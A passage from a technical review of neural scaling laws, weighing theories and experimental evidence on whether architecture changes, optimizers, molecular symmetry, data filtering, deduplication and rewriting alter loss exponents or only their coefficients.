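For TinyStories, ten times the data should let a model use a context 3.7 times longer and cut its reducible loss by 35%. The researchers trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers on both collections, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. After rescaling by r and h, the losses at different context lengths also lay on nearly the same curve, which is a more demanding test than matching a single slope.

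The prediction has no adjustable parameters, but measuring r and h required some choices. Counting every possible context is impossible, so the researchers estimated h from the losses of trained models, and several architectures gave similar values. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones, and the researchers used the first. The two predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so they're weak evidence that β varies between datasets. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current systems train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

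According to this theory, better data raises β if it makes correlations fade more slowly with distance or makes uncertainty fall faster as context grows. For example, lowering r from 0.88 to 0.80 would raise β from 0.185 to 0.203. Selecting long, coherent documents might do that. Removing random errors probably would not, since errors scattered evenly through a text weaken its correlations by about the same factor at every distance.

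The theory's prediction also depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect deep networks that learn quickly within their usable context to share an exponent and differ in their coefficients. Shallow networks would need far too much data to use long contexts, so their curves should be flatter. The researchers leave open whether an undiscovered design could have a steeper curve.

### When the learner matters

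Some practitioners make a looser case that scaling laws are a property of the dataset. In a large natural dataset, a few broad patterns account for most of the variation, followed by many finer ones whose importance declines as a power law. Simple linear networks learn such patterns in order of importance. If large nonlinear networks do roughly the same, every sufficiently general architecture learns the same patterns in the same order, and a bigger model or a longer run learns more of them. The rate at which importance declines then sets the exponent. Architectures still differ in efficiency, and one that cannot express part of the data may scale worse. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* derives this result for linear models, showing that α and β both equal s if importance falls as the power −(1+s) of rank. It is uncertain whether the result extends to the nonlinear networks used in practice.

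Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, examined that step by comparing a network that only learns how to combine its initial random features with one that also adapts those features during training. If the first network's loss falls as t^−p, where t is the number of training steps and p is below 1, the second's falls with the exponent 2p/(1+p). For p = 0.3, the exponent rises to 0.46. When every step uses new data, this is also the exponent for data. The exponent for parameters doesn't change. On easier tasks, where p is above 1, learning features lowers the loss but changes neither exponent.

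All modern language models learn features, so this result alone doesn't imply that one transformer will scale differently from another. A more relevant result from the same theory is that p depends on the network's activation function (the nonlinear step applied inside each layer) as well as on the task. For one target function, the formulas give an exponent of 0.57 with ReLU, a common activation function, and 0.33 with its square. Changing the activation function also changed the slope in experiments with real networks trained on simple curves.

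The theory also predicted the rate of improvement on a large set of handwritten digits, but on photographs the loss eventually fell faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues used squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language models are trained with a different loss and more elaborate optimizers. Their work shows that architecture can change an exponent, but not that the usual changes to transformers do.

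The exponent can also depend on the order of learning. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) considers learners that can eventually acquire the same features, but in different orders. In an idealized model where feature importance falls as rank to the power −1.6, a learner that skips some early features while acquiring later ones can have an exponent anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40. This result undermines the frequency theory's assumption that every learner acquires the most useful skills first, and without that assumption the text alone cannot determine the exponent.

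### Universal exponents

In some situations, an exponent depends on neither data nor architecture. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* shows that when a network has far more training examples than parameters, the gap between its loss and the loss's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, regardless of the data or architecture. Liu and Gore argue that large language models also have universal exponents, but for other reasons, with a separate mechanism each for training, width and depth.

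The first involves softmax, the function that turns a network's internal scores into probabilities. In most contexts only a few next tokens are plausible, so the correct probabilities are concentrated on those few. For the right token's probability to approach 1, its score has to keep rising relative to the others, but the training signal that raises it keeps shrinking. Liu and Gore report that the loss then falls as training time to the power −1/3, where training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When a model sees new text at every step, this time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so β = 1/3.

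The second mechanism is superposition. A network represents many more features than its internal state has dimensions (its width), so the features overlap and interfere, which adds an error proportional to 1/width. The third is averaging across layers. Successive layers make small, similar corrections, and averaging over them leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3) and both errors shrink as N^(-1/3), so α = 1/3. The formula for the compute exponent then gives γ = (1/3 × 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/6 ≈ 0.167, which lies between the two Chinchilla estimates of 0.155 and 0.178.

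In this theory, feature frequencies and architectural details determine how large each error is, but not how fast it shrinks. Better data still helps, since lowering B by 10% with β at 1/3 makes each token worth 1.37 of the old ones at every budget. In the theory, the number of training steps also matters more than the number of unique tokens. Liu and Gore suggest that once a dataset is diverse enough, further passes over it can keep reducing the loss.

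Like their Chinchilla fit, their main fits to Pythia and to Farseer, a third family of models, impose the theoretical exponents, so a good match is weak evidence for those values. The appendices contain a better test, in which the exponents are free:

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (four models) | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
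| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The data exponents are close to 1/3 for models that different groups trained. The fits for model size are less exact. The Farseer parameter exponent is more than three standard errors from the prediction, and the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors away. The uncertainty is probably larger than these standard errors, because Liu and Gore chose which runs to leave out. They dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest losses, because the law applies only after enough training. That is reasonable if the theory is right, but it also removes some of the runs most likely to contradict the theory.

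A larger gap is that none of these fits compares a dataset before and after cleaning. Three model families have similar exponents, which suggests that β doesn't vary much among the datasets developers ordinarily use. Strict filtering or rewriting of the data might still change it.

Liu and Gore also suggest how their result could fit with the lower exponents, between 0.14 and 0.19, that Cagnetta and colleagues predict. Early in training, a model's probabilities are fairly flat, and the exponent may depend on the data. Later, the probabilities become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3. If so, the popular claim could look true in small experiments but fail in large ones. A cleaner dataset might bring a model to the later stage sooner. This would make the curve steeper over a limited range, but the lasting effect would be a lower coefficient.

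In this theory, architecture could also improve the exponent. Liu and Gore note that if layers carried out successive steps of one smooth calculation, instead of averaging out each other's errors, the depth error would shrink as 1/depth³. With the best balance of width and depth, α would then rise from 1/3 to 3/7 (about 0.43). Current transformers don't appear to work that way, but the theory implies that a fundamentally new design is more likely to improve the exponent than a better data filter.

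### What each theory predicts

The theories differ more about data than about architecture. Most predict that ordinary architecture changes affect only the coefficients, and the feature-learning theory is the main exception. To test a theory convincingly, a researcher would measure the property it relies on before and after an intervention, then check whether β changes by the predicted amount. This is easiest for the context theory, since the researcher can estimate r by counting tokens in the filtered text before training any model. The predictions below assume that the test text stays the same.

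| Theory | Removing noise | Removing duplicates | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension | Higher exponent if the noise added dimensions | Coefficient only | Coefficient only, unless it represents the data in fewer dimensions |
| Skill frequency | Coefficient only, if the noise diluted all skills equally | Higher exponent if rare skills gain relative to common ones | Coefficient only |
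| Reach of context | Coefficient only, if the errors were spread evenly | Coefficient only, unless correlations fade at a different rate | Coefficient only, among deep networks that learn quickly within their context |
| Feature learning | Exponent changes if the relative importance of patterns changes | Exponent changes if the relative importance of patterns changes | Exponent can change |
| Universal exponents | Coefficient only | Coefficient only | Coefficient only, unless it replaces softmax or changes how width or depth reduces error |

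## Do changes of architecture leave the exponent alone?

Most theories predict that a new architecture changes only the coefficients, and early experiments supported this. Swapping parts within the transformer still seems to have little effect on the exponent. But replacing an older network design with the transformer has changed the exponent, and so has building physical symmetry into networks that model molecules.

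### Early evidence for parallel curves

The idea that architecture changes only the constant is older than large transformers. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on increasingly large subsets of a dataset, picked the best model size for each subset and plotted error against the amount of data.

| Task | What they compared | Data exponents |
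|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTMs with two and four layers, and a recurrent highway network | 0.066, equal to within about 1% |
| Recognizing speech | Deep Speech 2 and an attention-based model | 0.299, equal to within about 1% |
| Predicting characters | One network with two optimizers, SGD and Adam | 0.094 and 0.095 |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) and a recurrent highway network both read a text one token at a time, but they are wired differently inside. The LSTM carries a memory of fixed size. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer one, but as the data grew, both improved at the same rate. Exponents differed between tasks, from about 0.07 for words to 0.35 for images. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* later also reported parallel curves for translation.

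Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything that changes the exponent, and suggested that future work look at data handling, including filtering. The claim that data quality changes the exponent therefore began as a proposal for research.

Their evidence on architecture has two weaknesses. The designs were similar, since every language and speech model in the table used recurrent layers. The curves also show loss against data, and curves that are parallel when plotted against data need not be parallel when plotted against compute. The best size for the two-layer LSTM grew as D^0.69, and for the four-layer one as D^0.78. If compute is proportional to model size times data, their losses fell as C^(−0.039) and C^(−0.037). The difference is small, but it doesn't appear in a plot of loss against data.

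When Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of transformers, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. By their parameter exponent, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters, so shape can matter to a developer even if it changes only the coefficient. Only models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions deviated from the common trend.

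Kaplan's team also compared transformers with LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the beginning of a passage but did worse on later ones. The transformer's advantage therefore depended on how much earlier text was available, which the average loss over a passage does not show.

### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent. They trained three families of small models on the same web text: a one-layer LSTM, a 2017-style transformer and a modern transformer. The two transformers differ in their activation function, the normalization that keeps internal signals in a stable range, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family,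 trained on 40 tokens per parameter and subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 nats from every loss.

| Family | Parameters | Compute exponent | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 | 31,000× |
| 2017-style transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 | 1,700× |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. With these exponents, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The claim that architecture only changes the constant is therefore false for these two designs, unless something other than architecture flattened the LSTM's curve.

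Within the experiment, the two transformers' scaling curves are nearly parallel. Their exponents differ by 0.004, which is more than the formal uncertainty of the fits, but that uncertainty leaves out errors from imperfect tuning. If the difference is real, the modern transformer's gain would grow by about 11% per tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 2.5 between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁵ operations. It is therefore risky to treat the curves as parallel over that whole range.

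The same experiments show that gains in the constant don't multiply when changes are combined. When Gundlach's team changed four components one at a time, the product of the separate gains was 3.55 times. Changing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33 times. They suspect that components are adapted to one another, so putting one old component into a modern network does more harm than using a complete set of old ones.

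The LSTM result is open to serious objections. The models were tiny. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer would have used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the researchers extend their curves almost five orders of magnitude further, to 1.3 × 10²², to estimate progress up to 2023. In a sensitivity test, they kept the losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain, normally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach 4.4 nats under the fitted law, and the largest LSTM would have used only about 10¹⁷.

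The comparison also rests on one main LSTM design. A two-layer version did worse at every size and had an even flatter curve, so the number of layers was probably not the problem. More worryingly, the LSTM's training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens, while the transformers learned from passages of 128. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper.

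The floor is a less likely explanation. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each family, within limits, all three floors came out near 1.9. Assuming a floor anywhere from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the exponents only a little.

Experiments on speech also suggest that architecture can change the exponent. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of a recording from 23,000 hours of voice commands. Both families approached the same irreducible loss, but reducible loss fell with compute as C^(−0.167) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for the transformers. Doubling compute therefore removed about 11% of the reducible loss for LSTMs and 13% for transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the two curves cross. This support is modest because the exponents are closer together than in Gundlach's experiment,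 Droppo and Elibol give no uncertainty for them, and they used one learning-rate schedule for all sizes.

### A growing gain without a new exponent

A gain can grow with scale even when α and β stay the same. Gundlach's team illustrate this with the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute to Hoffmann's. They assume the 2022 Chinchilla law is correct and calculate the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice instead.

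Under that advice, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as C^(−0.076), while the size term falls as C^(−0.25). The size term matters most at small budgets. At large ones, the slow data term takes over and the curve flattens to about half the slope that the best allocation would give. The formula implies these gains from switching to the Chinchilla allocation:

| Compute under Kaplan's allocation (operations) | Gain from switching |
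|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁵ | 46× |

The gain first shrinks and then grows. It shrinks because Kaplan's allocation is close to the best one near 10¹⁹ operations. Neither a constant factor nor a single change of exponent describes this pattern. The calculation also doesn't show what developers actually gained, since many may not have followed Kaplan's advice.

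Two architectures may need different ratios of parameters to tokens. If a researcher scales both with a rule that suits only one, the other can appear to have a worse exponent, so each architecture needs its own search for the best allocation.

### Newer architectures

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison, covering more than 100 models of at least ten designs. The standard transformer had one of the steepest curves, although it wasn't always the best model at a given size. Slight variants of it had similar slopes, while some designs that replaced or approximated attention (the mechanism that lets each token draw on the others) scaled badly. From the "base" to the "large" size, loss fell by about 8% for the standard transformer and about 3% for the Performer, which approximates attention to save compute.

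The slopes that Tay et al. report are not exponents in the sense used here. Their slope for the transformer is 0.54, and a power law with that exponent would halve the loss with 3.6 times the compute, but the loss fell only from 2.47 to 1.49 nats as the compute for one pass through the model rose 53-fold. They fitted straight lines without subtracting a floor, and they trained every model for the same number of steps, so the curves show the effect of larger models on a fixed amount of data. They also warn that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly, which makes that design's low slope unreliable. The rankings do show that a comparison at one size can pick the wrong design, but they are weaker evidence about α or γ.

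A much larger experiment found almost no difference in slope between two quite different designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole passage in parallel during training. It used 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss at any given budget.

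| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer slope | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM slope | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The transformer's slope is slightly higher at every ratio, but this need not mean that it will eventually catch up, because Beck and colleagues fitted the slopes without subtracting a floor, which makes the better model look flatter. Suppose the floor is 1.8 nats, the transformer's loss is 2.80 and xLSTM's is 2.74. Reducible loss is then a smaller share of xLSTM's total. If both designs had the same true exponent and the transformer's apparent slope was 0.050, xLSTM's would be 0.048. The table is therefore compatible with architecture changing only the coefficient.

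Beck and colleagues offer a plausible reason for a constant gain. With compute allocated optimally for each design, xLSTM and transformer models of the same size reached about the same loss. xLSTM needs less compute per token, so a fixed compute budget can train a larger model. The size of this advantage depends on passage length, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the length, while the compute for xLSTM's memory grows in proportion to it. If developers also lengthened passages as budgets grew, xLSTM's advantage would increase even if the exponents were identical at every fixed length.

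Among designs now in use, mixture-of-experts models are the strongest candidate for a gain that grows with scale. They contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so most parameters are inactive for any given token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that their compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary "dense" transformer grows as a power of the compute budget. Its fitted law predicts a gain of more than 7 times at 10²² operations when about 3% of the parameters are active. The researchers fitted the law to configurations with gains below 6 times, and it passed a test on those with higher gains. Gundlach's team instead assumed a constant gain of 2 times, based on other published comparisons, but acknowledged that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might change that.

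It is less clear which exponent, if any, the experts change. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) treats both α and β as functions of the number of experts. As support, it cites an earlier finding that models with more experts do best with more tokens and fewer active parameters. But extra experts would cause the same shift if they reduced the coefficient A and left both exponents unchanged, because α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β at the best allocation. Separating the two explanations would require holding the number of experts fixed and measuring the slopes over a wide range of budgets.

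Optimizers are the rules that turn error signals into changes to the parameters, and most of the evidence suggests that a better one lowers the coefficient rather than changing the exponent. Gundlach's team found nearly parallel curves for SGD and AdamW, a standard optimizer. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports slopes of about 0.05 for AdamW, a newer optimizer called Muon and a variant of Muon, with compute savings of 1.55 and 2.01 times for the newer two. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) appears to disagree, because its separate fits give AdamW and Muon different exponents and predict that Muon will fall behind at 7 billion parameters. But the differences in α and β almost cancel, leaving compute exponents of 0.100 and 0.098. Muon falls behind only because its fitted loss floor is 0.07 nats higher, and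 that floor represents the entropy of text, which an optimizer should not change. The predicted gap at 7 billion parameters is also just 0.002 nats, less than the typical error of either fit. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) makes the fits more stable by giving all optimizers the same exponents, but this assumes that optimizers don't change them. The evidence on Muon is still mixed. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one finding that Muon needs only 52% of AdamW's compute at large scale and another that its advantage shrinks to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

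### Symmetry in models of molecules

The clearest case of architecture changing the exponents comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while an "equivariant" network has it built in.

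They used 34 million training samples and compared four designs in which atoms exchange information with their neighbors:

| Network | Treatment of rotation | α | β | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from examples | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
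| eSEN | Uses more detailed geometric features that turn with the molecule | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

Halving the loss takes about 130 times the compute for the unconstrained network and less than 6 times for eSEN. Their exponents differ by far more than the few hundredths that separate most disputed exponents in language modeling. The floor is also less of a problem, because the fitted floors were close to zero and the compute exponents came out similar whether the researchers fitted the best losses directly or calculated γ from α and β.

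The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so comparing them can't prove that symmetry is the cause. Allowing eSEN to use more detailed geometric features also made its curve steeper, and this test helps because it stays within one design. Tuning is still a concern because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned three designs at about one million parameters and took eSEN's settings from earlier work. Every model had to fit on a single processor, so the slopes may not continue at industrial scale.

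They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the same symmetry by showing it five rotated copies of each molecule and penalizing its errors on them. The data exponent rose slightly, the parameter exponent fell, and the compute exponent stayed about the same. Because the copies made each training step use six times as much compute, the network needed more compute to reach a given loss. They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Adding rotated copies prevented overfitting and restored the original slope of about 0.14, but did not improve on it. On this task, changing the architecture changed the slope of the curve and enriching the data did not, which is the reverse of the popular claim.

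A reduction in the data's dimension seems too small to explain these results, although it is the cause that Sharma and Kaplan's theory would suggest. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotations account for only three dimensions. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that explaining the effect requires a new theory.

### What makes a change tilt the curve?

One explanation is that reducible loss has several parts, and an architecture can handle one of them badly. Suppose an old architecture starts with 0.8 nats of reducible loss from local patterns and 0.2 from distant context. As compute grows, the first part falls with an exponent of 0.20, but the second falls with an exponent of only 0.05 because the architecture uses distant context poorly. A new architecture fixes this problem, so both parts fall with an exponent of 0.20.

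| Compute relative to the start | Old design's reducible loss | Share from distant context | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.0× |
| 100 | 0.48 | 33% | 2.5× |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 50% | 10× |

The two designs are equal at the start, so a small experiment would show no benefit. The gain grows because the neglected part makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. An improvement that lowered both parts by the same percentage would shift the curve without changing its slope.

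This account fits the LSTM, which must store everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token. It would also explain why LSTMs fell behind on later tokens in Kaplan's comparison. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues gives a reason for the gap to widen with more training data, which lets a model learn from words further back. The xLSTM results suggest that a better memory can remove most of the problem even if the model still reads in sequence. Researchers could test the account by measuring the transformer's gain over the LSTM separately for early and late tokens at several budgets. If the LSTM is limited by its use of distant context, the gain should grow mainly on the late tokens.

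Equivariant networks suggest that an architecture can also change the exponent by building in an exact rule that an ordinary network would have to keep learning from examples. Text has no known symmetry as exact as the rotation of a molecule, so this may be hard to do in language models.

Changes to normalization or position encoding seem to help a transformer learn the same patterns more efficiently, which would lower the coefficient. The activation function may be an exception, because in Bordelon's theory it can change the exponent. But when Gundlach's team changed it together with three other components, the exponent moved by only 0.004.

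A good fit to a power law does not rule out a bottleneck in today's transformers. The LSTM's curve was also nearly straight over the range that Gundlach's team measured, and its weakness became clear only when it was compared with an architecture whose curve was steeper.

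## Does filtering or deduplicating text change the exponent?

The largest direct test reported that the fitted data exponent β fell as filtering proceeded, which fits poorly with the popular claim that better data raises the exponent. The compute exponent barely changed, and the fits are too unstable to establish small differences. Several other studies use formulas with a fixed exponent, so they can't test whether it changes. The best-explained change in slope occurs when a strict filter leaves too little text for a long training run and the model has to train on the same text repeatedly.

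### The QualityPajama experiment

Ardalani and colleagues built QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained more than 2,000 Llama-style models on it, roughly 100 per dataset. No run repeated a document unless the dataset itself contained copies. They measured loss on held-out Common Crawl text and on 16 English collections from the Pile, a public dataset of varied text.

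Fourteen of the datasets are natural text at different stages of filtering, starting from about 3 trillion tokens:

- The "NSFW" filter removes pages with offensive or inappropriate content.
- The "aesthetic" filter removes pages with placeholder text, stray program code or an unusually high share of letters and digits.
- PageRank filtering sorts pages into high, medium, low and unknown by how prominent they are in the web's network of links.
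- Deduplication finds groups of near-identical pages and keeps the one that a language model finds easiest to predict. The similarity threshold ranges from 0.7 to 1.0 (exact copies).
- A grammar filter sorts documents by average sentence length.

For the other nine datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style articles, as questions and answers, or as textbook chapters. Each style makes up 33%, 67% or 100% of a dataset, and natural text fills the rest.

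These are the fitted constants for the main filtering sequence. The last two datasets both start from the third.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| After the NSFW filter | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| After the aesthetic filter | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
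| Then high PageRank only | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

β falls from 0.23 to 0.16 along the sequence, so each successive dataset has a flatter data curve. α rises, then falls. Because the two partly offset each other, γ stays between 0.10 and 0.13 and ends slightly below where it began.

Filtering still helped, because it cut the coefficient B by a factor of ten. At 20 billion tokens, the data term B/D^β is 6.6 for the starting text and 3.9 for the deduplicated text. The starting text's steeper curve would close that gap only beyond about 3 trillion tokens, about 70 times the longest run in this part of the study. Taken at face value, these fits suggest that filtering lowers the coefficient but makes the exponent worse.

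The rewritten text gives the popular claim more support. These are the fits for the question-and-answer style, with γ calculated from α and β:

| Training text | A | α | B | β | E | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.321 | 1.42 | 0.174 |
| 33% rewritten | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 | 0.186 |
| 67% rewritten | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 | 0.198 |
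| All rewritten | 14,378 | 0.47 | 1,586 | 0.291 | 1.43 | 0.180 |

Both mixtures have higher β and γ than natural text alone. By these constants, the 67% mixture has the lowest loss at 10²¹ operations, and the 33% mixture overtakes it at around 10²⁴, only because its fitted floor is 0.12 lower. Reaching that crossover would take hundreds of times the compute of the largest run in this part of the study.

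### How reliable are the fitted exponents?

The rank correlation between the coefficient A and the exponent α is 0.88 across the filtered datasets and 0.93 across the rewritten ones. Between B and β, it is 0.96 and 0.97. Ardalani and colleagues interpret this as a tradeoff in the data, where interventions that improve an exponent tend to worsen its coefficient. Fitting error would produce the same pattern, because a fit can offset an exponent that is too high with a coefficient that is too large. The correlations therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

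The floors are a more serious problem. A floor of 0.05 nats would mean an ideal reader could predict web text almost perfectly. In an appendix, Ardalani's team fitted the standard formula to 299 pairs of training and test sets, and the floor came out below 0.1 in 59% of them. They then refitted with a penalty that pulls the floor toward a target, which reduced the failures to 3.3%. The exponents still differed consistently between datasets, and the team concludes that the shifts are real.

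The refit shows that collapsing floors don't fully explain the differences in exponents. But its target for the floor is 5% of a quantity calculated from word frequencies, and the 5% is an empirical scaling factor. If that quantity were 10 bits, the target would be about 0.35 nats, far below the 1.7 to 1.8 nats of the Chinchilla fits. A stable floor can still be wrong enough to distort the exponent. The paper tries several formulas but never requires the datasets to share exponents, so it doesn't test whether differences in coefficients and floors alone would explain the losses equally well.

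It is unclear what the filtering constants measure. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of the starting text, they give a loss of about 11.5, only slightly below the 11.8 nats expected from guessing at random among the tokenizer's 128,000 tokens. The value is more plausible as a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, but perplexity can't fall below 1 and these floors do. The exponents in the first table are therefore not comparable with Chinchilla's, and probably not with those in the second table.

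Other results in the study support this. In the main fit, exact deduplication lowers β from 0.171 to 0.156, but in a separate list of exponents in the appendix, it raises β from 0.195 to 0.209. Natural Common Crawl text has a β of 0.23 in the filtering experiments and 0.32 in the rewriting experiments, which used smaller models and up to 200 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. The text may not be identical in the two sets of experiments, but the difference in β between them is larger than the effect of filtering.

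A filter's effect on β also depends heavily on the test text. When Ardalani's team ranked the filtered datasets by β on one test set and then on another, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.32. The average was 0.91 for the rewritten datasets, so rewriting seems to have a more consistent effect across most kinds of text. The study gives little support to the idea that word frequencies set the exponent, because the slopes of the filtered datasets' token-frequency curves had almost no correlation with β.

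Training settings may have distorted all the curves. Every model, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters, used the same peak learning rate and processed a million tokens per update. The shortest runs, at 100 million tokens, therefore got only about 100 updates. Kaplan's team had a similar problem with small models. The settings were the same for every dataset, so they are less likely to have caused the differences between datasets than to have affected the absolute size of the exponents. However, cleaner text might suffer less from a very short run.

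Ardalani and colleagues also report that the curves often cross, and they warn against choosing data based on small experiments. The warning is sensible even if the particular crossovers are uncertain. For instance, the curves for the NSFW-filtered text and the high-PageRank text meet at around 10¹⁸ operations if γ is rounded to two decimals, and close to 10²³ if γ is calculated from α and β.

### Is deduplication worth a hundredfold saving?

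In the study, removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text but made training 100 times more compute-efficient. If the models had learned nothing from the duplicates, each remaining token would be worth about 1.2 of the old ones, and the compute-equivalent gain would also be about 1.2. A gain of 100 requires the duplicates to have done a great deal of harm.

The reported savings are inconsistent. Exact deduplication reportedly needs 100 times less compute than no deduplication, and removing near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.7 reportedly needs 10 times less than exact deduplication. Together, these imply that removing near-duplicates needs 1,000 times less compute than no deduplication, but the reported factor is 300. The gains may come from different points on the curves, in which case a single number doesn't describe any of them well.

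The published constants are also inconsistent. At 10²¹ operations, the values of A, B, α and β give a gain of about 13 from exact deduplication, while the separately published compute curves for the same two datasets give more than 100. A gap this large is unsurprising when γ is near 0.12, because a 10% difference in reducible loss is then equivalent to 2.4 times the compute.

These curves also extend well past the experiments. For the text before deduplication, the formula predicts that the best model trained with 10²¹ operations would have about 0.2 billion parameters and use 770 billion tokens, but no run in the filtering experiments used more than 40 billion tokens. Deduplication clearly lowered the loss in this study, but the size of the saving is unknown.

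### Better data and the balance of parameters and tokens

In Ardalani and colleagues' fits, the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens depends heavily on data quality. At the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of parameters varies between datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182.

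That budget is about 20,000 times larger than their largest filtering run. Extrapolating that far greatly magnifies both small differences in the allocation exponents and errors in the formula. *Skaling* found that fitting a different formula to the same runs changed the best ratio by a factor of 100 at frontier scale. A spread of 182 is therefore weak evidence that the datasets need such different ratios.

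*DeepSeek LLM*, DeepSeek's 2024 report on its first language models, is often cited for the idea that data quality changes the exponent. It found that with what DeepSeek considered better data, the best model size grew faster with compute, so a larger share of any extra compute should go to parameters. That can happen because the data exponent β rose or because the parameter exponent α fell, so the finding doesn't show that loss falls faster with compute.

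The QualityPajama results suggest the opposite allocation. The exponent for model size is 0.48 for the starting text and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the filtered versions, so with cleaner text, more of the extra compute should go to tokens. The disagreement may come from different filters and definitions of quality, or it may be an artifact of the repeated text that Porian's team suspected in DeepSeek's runs.

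### Laws in which quality only rescales the data

If each token of better text is worth a fixed number of ordinary tokens, quality changes the constant B but not the exponent β. Two studies fit laws of this kind to language models, and both assume that quality does not change β.

Subramanyam and colleagues trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They replaced half of the tokens with random ones in up to half of the documents. Their law fits all seven noise levels with a single exponent, β, of about 0.395.

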